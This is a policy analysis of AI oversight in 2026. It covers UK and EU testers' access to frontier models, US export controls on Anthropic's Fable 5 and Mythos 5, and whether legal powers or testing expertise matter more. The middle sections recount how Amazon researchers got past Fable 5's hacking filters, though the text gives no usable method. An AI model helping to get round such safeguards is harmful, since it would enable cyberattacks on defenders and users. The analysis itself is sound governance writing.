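American policy fits the timing best. Schaefer reported in May that Washington opposed Anthropic giving Mythos to more organisations. UK AISI was already working with the model by then, so a policy against adding recipients would have hurt the EU much more than Britain. In June the US temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5. UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1 in the same month that the White House request became public. It tested Mythos 5.2 before launch, and the launch came four weeks after reports of the reversal.

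The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official who told Politico that the US applied this policy to "every new frontier model". By that account, Britain had to wait for the American review, and UK AISI would have no time to test a model before release if the developer launched it soon after that review.

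Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 offers some support. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners, but it did not say that officials had told it to exclude UK AISI. Politico reported the White House request more than three weeks after the launch, and nobody has publicly established when officials first made it.

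This explanation does not easily account for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave it to UK AISI before releasing it on 3 September, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra in time, or they may have approached Anthropic first. The two companies may also have responded differently to the same request.

### What the companies stood to gain

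OpenAI had a commercial reason to cooperate with the EU. Anthropic was withholding a model that European governments badly wanted, and LaCasse describes its competitors as presenting themselves as alternatives. A ministry or utility that relies on GPT-5.5-Cyber for its defences may well become a paying customer. Cooperating in May was also an easy way to make a good impression on the AI Office three months before it could impose fines.

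Anthropic plausibly limited access to Mythos for security reasons, since each new recipient of a strong hacking model could leak it. But the company also had to consider its relations with the US government. The two had clashed over military uses of Anthropic's models, and the company had been left out of a deal to supply AI for classified networks. Its executives may have been reluctant to start another dispute, this time over foreign testers, although no public evidence confirms this.

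### Two developers, the same overseers

Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with the same testers and had signed the same EU Code of Practice. Yet in September, ENISA received OpenAI's newest model within about a week but did not have Anthropic's at all. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch but not Mythos 5.1. Differences in the overseers' skill cannot explain why the two developers treated the same overseer differently. The developers' aims, their models' markets or their dealings with Washington must have mattered too.

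The April test remains the best evidence that expertise wins access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview early to an experienced British institute with no legal power, but not to the EU's inexperienced AI Office, which has a binding law to enforce. But Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its institute already had a working relationship with Anthropic, so this one decision cannot show how much the institute's skill mattered. Better evidence would be how several developers treat an equally skilled tester without Britain's ties to Washington, or whether Anthropic becomes more forthcoming after the AI Office builds a strong testing team.

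One case, however, shows that a developer can stop giving a skilled tester early access. In September UK AISI had the staff to test Mythos 5.1 but no way to get it before launch. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called the exclusion "just the start of what is to come", and thought it unserious for Britain to base its AI strategy on UK AISI for more than another two years. The test of Mythos 5.2 suggests that McBride was too quick to see a lasting trend, but Britain regained access after a policy change in Washington, and another change could end it.

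## What can legal powers do that expertise cannot?

UK AISI could only ask for access, so Anthropic broke no rule when it launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test. Three months earlier, in June 2026, the US government, after first making a request, had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

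### Asked, then ordered

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who defend software. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

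On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, and by about 10 pm users had lost access.

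This sequence is unusually good evidence about legal form because officials made much the same demand of Anthropic twice in one day, first as a request and then as an order. Anthropic refused the request but obeyed the order, though the officials had acquired no new testers in between.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the decision but confirmed that the company was complying.

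### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a regulation on exports that help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the government said it was concerned that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models.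 But the letter did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible, and it also applied to citizens of allied countries.

Export law is hard to apply to Fable 5 because it covers the release of technology, and customers receive only the model's answers. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But customers never see the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department's export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The government could argue that a rival can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

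Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the authority plausible. The weights clearly count as technology, although controlling them would affect Anthropic's staff, not its customers. Some of a model's answers might also count if they helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. A ban on every answer to every foreigner is harder to justify. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

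A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the threat of a ruling mattered less than it might have. For the 18 days the controls lasted, a legally doubtful order constrained Anthropic as firmly as a sound one would have, because a company that disobeys an order while waiting for a judge to rule risks penalties.

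### What did officials know?

Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company checked who was right by giving the same tasks to other models, and that several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outsiders supported it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts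 signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The role of government experts before the order is unclear. An unnamed White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, had looked at Amazon's findings. At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were the job of CAISI, in another part of the department. His answer does not show that CAISI had examined the jailbreak by 12 June.

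CAISI did work on the case afterwards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. CAISI has not published its findings, and Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that, a few days after a 2 June executive order on testing models, officials told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. The executive order had divided testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role.

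Officials could still defend a quick stop. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way around them would have been serious. Nobody could be sure within a day that a narrow jailbreak would stay narrow. But these reasons better justify a pause of a few days, while experts compare the model with its rivals, than an 18-day ban.

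The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that officials were preparing to act before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had given 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, though Sacks denied any connection.

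### How the controls ended, and what they changed

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). According to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026), there were about 100 of these organisations, and Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

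By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which of these changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

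The new filter would probably not exist without the order, but its value is less certain. It stops Fable 5 from doing something that weaker models still do, and Anthropic says it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The promised earlier access may prove more useful, since it would give government testers time to find a more serious fault before the model is released to the public.

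The order also seems to have affected OpenAI. On 26 June the company limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers at the government's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI did not want such requests to become the normal procedure, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, but it complied. It had seen Anthropic refuse a request two weeks earlier and knew what refusing might lead to. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

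Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, points out that the executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. But when Representative Ami Bera asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary route. Anthropic kept coordinating with the government over who could have Mythos 5 even after the licence requirement ended.

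The drawback of acting this way is unpredictability. Christopher Padilla, a former export official under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). A developer that cannot tell which faults will trigger a ban has little guidance on which to fix, and it may start telling the government less.

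### Evidence, witnesses and staying power

Law can also make a company give evidence. In August, Representative Greg Casar requested hearings on that summer's security incidents and wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath (Representative Casar's office). UK AISI cannot put anyone under oath. But a witness can answer truthfully and reveal little if the questioner does not know what to ask, and California's subpoenas to OpenAI had already produced mostly public material.

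Law can also protect whistleblowers. A testing institute can promise an engineer confidentiality, but it cannot stop the engineer's employer from firing them. SB 53 gives some employees a right against retaliation that they can enforce in court. This protection is less useful if nobody at the agency that receives their reports can tell a serious warning about a model from a workplace grievance.

A statute should also last longer than the goodwill of a company or a government. A body without one, such as CAISI, can be vulnerable even if its researchers are skilled. In August, according to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, CAISI had no permanent director, and Representative Ro Khanna asked why the White House had reportedly removed two of its leaders. Its researchers may have been as skilled as ever. Rules made by executive order are fragile too. President Trump rescinded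 his predecessor's 2023 order on AI within days of taking office, whereas repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress.

But a statute can keep a power in place without ensuring that anyone remains willing to use it. As of July 2026, the export bureau had added no names to its blacklist of foreign organisations since October 2025, although it still had the powers it used against Anthropic in an afternoon. S&P Global cites CSIS as calling the gap the longest since 2008.

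### What can stop a law

Courts can narrow a law or block it before it has any effect. xAI has sued over a California law on disclosing training data and a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Neither law addresses frontier safety, but SB 53, which does, also works mainly by making developers publish information, so a ruling that a state may not force such disclosures could weaken it. UK AISI's voluntary tests face no similar risk, because a company that objects to one can decline it.

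Federal action can displace state rules. Koonin describes a December 2025 executive order meant to override state AI laws and a March 2026 framework in which the White House urged Congress to set one national standard. A president cannot repeal a state's statute by order, so the threat to SB 53 would come from Congress or a successful lawsuit. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state laws on developing AI but keep those on its use. It would also require independent audits of frontier developers, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. If Congress passed both the override and the audits, developers could face closer scrutiny than before.

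### Is frontier development too hard to verify?

Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, makes a more basic objection to regulating the development of AI, which is that it is harder to detect than the development of nuclear or biological weapons. Enrichment plants are large, governments can monitor the supply chains for the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that nuclear weapons need, and seismographs can detect explosions. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. A data centre training an AI model, however, looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Koonin adds that countries will abandon any agreement that deprives them of a military advantage, and that voters will not give up better medicine for long.

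This is a strong argument against expecting a treaty to stop secret AI programmes abroad, but a much weaker one against laws for known developers. California, for example, already knows who runs OpenAI and where it is. Koonin largely accepts this, and recommends that American developers keep detailed records of tests and incidents for a government body that could require them to fix problems. These requirements would go further than SB 53.

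Koonin's examples also understate how visible the largest projects are. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers, may well escape notice, but training the most capable models takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which suppliers can see. This objection will weaken as training becomes cheaper and small teams can reproduce what only a few companies can build now.

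Koonin also argues that banks accept supervision because they need a charter and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model. In June, Anthropic did neither, and shut off its best product within hours. It would have had to move its staff, computers and customers to escape. However, the restrictions lasted only 18 days, so the episode doesn't show that a developer would accept permanent supervision.

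Customers can leave more easily than the developer can. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Schiff's office warned that unpredictable restrictions encourage people to adopt open-weight Chinese models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the eight models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit. The episode supports Koonin on this point, because the order controlled Anthropic but not the capability that worried officials.

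### Substitutes or complements?

Governments have limited political effort, which they can put into passing laws or building a testing body. The better choice depends on whether the two are substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, or complements, so that each achieves little without the other.

Suppose we score a country's law and its enforcement capacity out of 10. If the two are substitutes, we add the scores, and if they are complements, we multiply them. One unit of political effort raises either the law score by one point or the capacity score by two, because hiring experts is less controversial than passing a statute. All the numbers are invented.

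| Country | How law and capacity combine | Now | After effort on law | After effort on capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong law (8), few experts (3) | Substitutes | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Strong law (8), few experts (3) | Complements | 24 | 27 | 40 |
| Weak law (1), many experts (7) | Substitutes | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Weak law (1), many experts (7) | Complements | 7 | 14 | 9 |

If law and capacity are substitutes, both countries should hire experts, because a point of capacity is cheaper than a point of law. If they are complements, the country with strong law and few experts should still hire, but the country with weaker law and many experts should legislate. The first country resembles the EU and the second resembles Britain, so the choice between the models makes a practical difference for Britain.

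The deterrence formula makes expertise and legal power complements, because it multiplies the chance of being caught and punished by the size of the penalty. But expertise can work without a penalty, as when OpenAI fixed flaws that CAISI found. The two aren't simple substitutes either, because no number of extra testers would have given UK AISI the power to withdraw Fable 5 from sale. Which one an overseer needs seems to depend on what it wants to achieve. Expertise can be enough when a developer is willing to fix a fault once it knows about it. An order can be enough to make an unwilling developer stop, as it was on 12 June, but the overseer also needs expertise to choose the right model to stop and to know when to allow it back.

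Laws often fund the people who enforce them, but the table also assumes that law and capacity come from separate efforts. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will charge large developers for the running costs of its new office. If each point of law also added one point of capacity, the substitutes model would no longer favour either legislating or hiring. Under the complements model, legislating would take the country with many experts to 16 instead of 14. The country with few experts would still do slightly better by hiring, which would take it to 40, than by legislating, which would take it to 36.

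A statute gives an agency a reason to ask for money, but legislators still have to approve it. The export bureau asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. At the July hearing, Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead.
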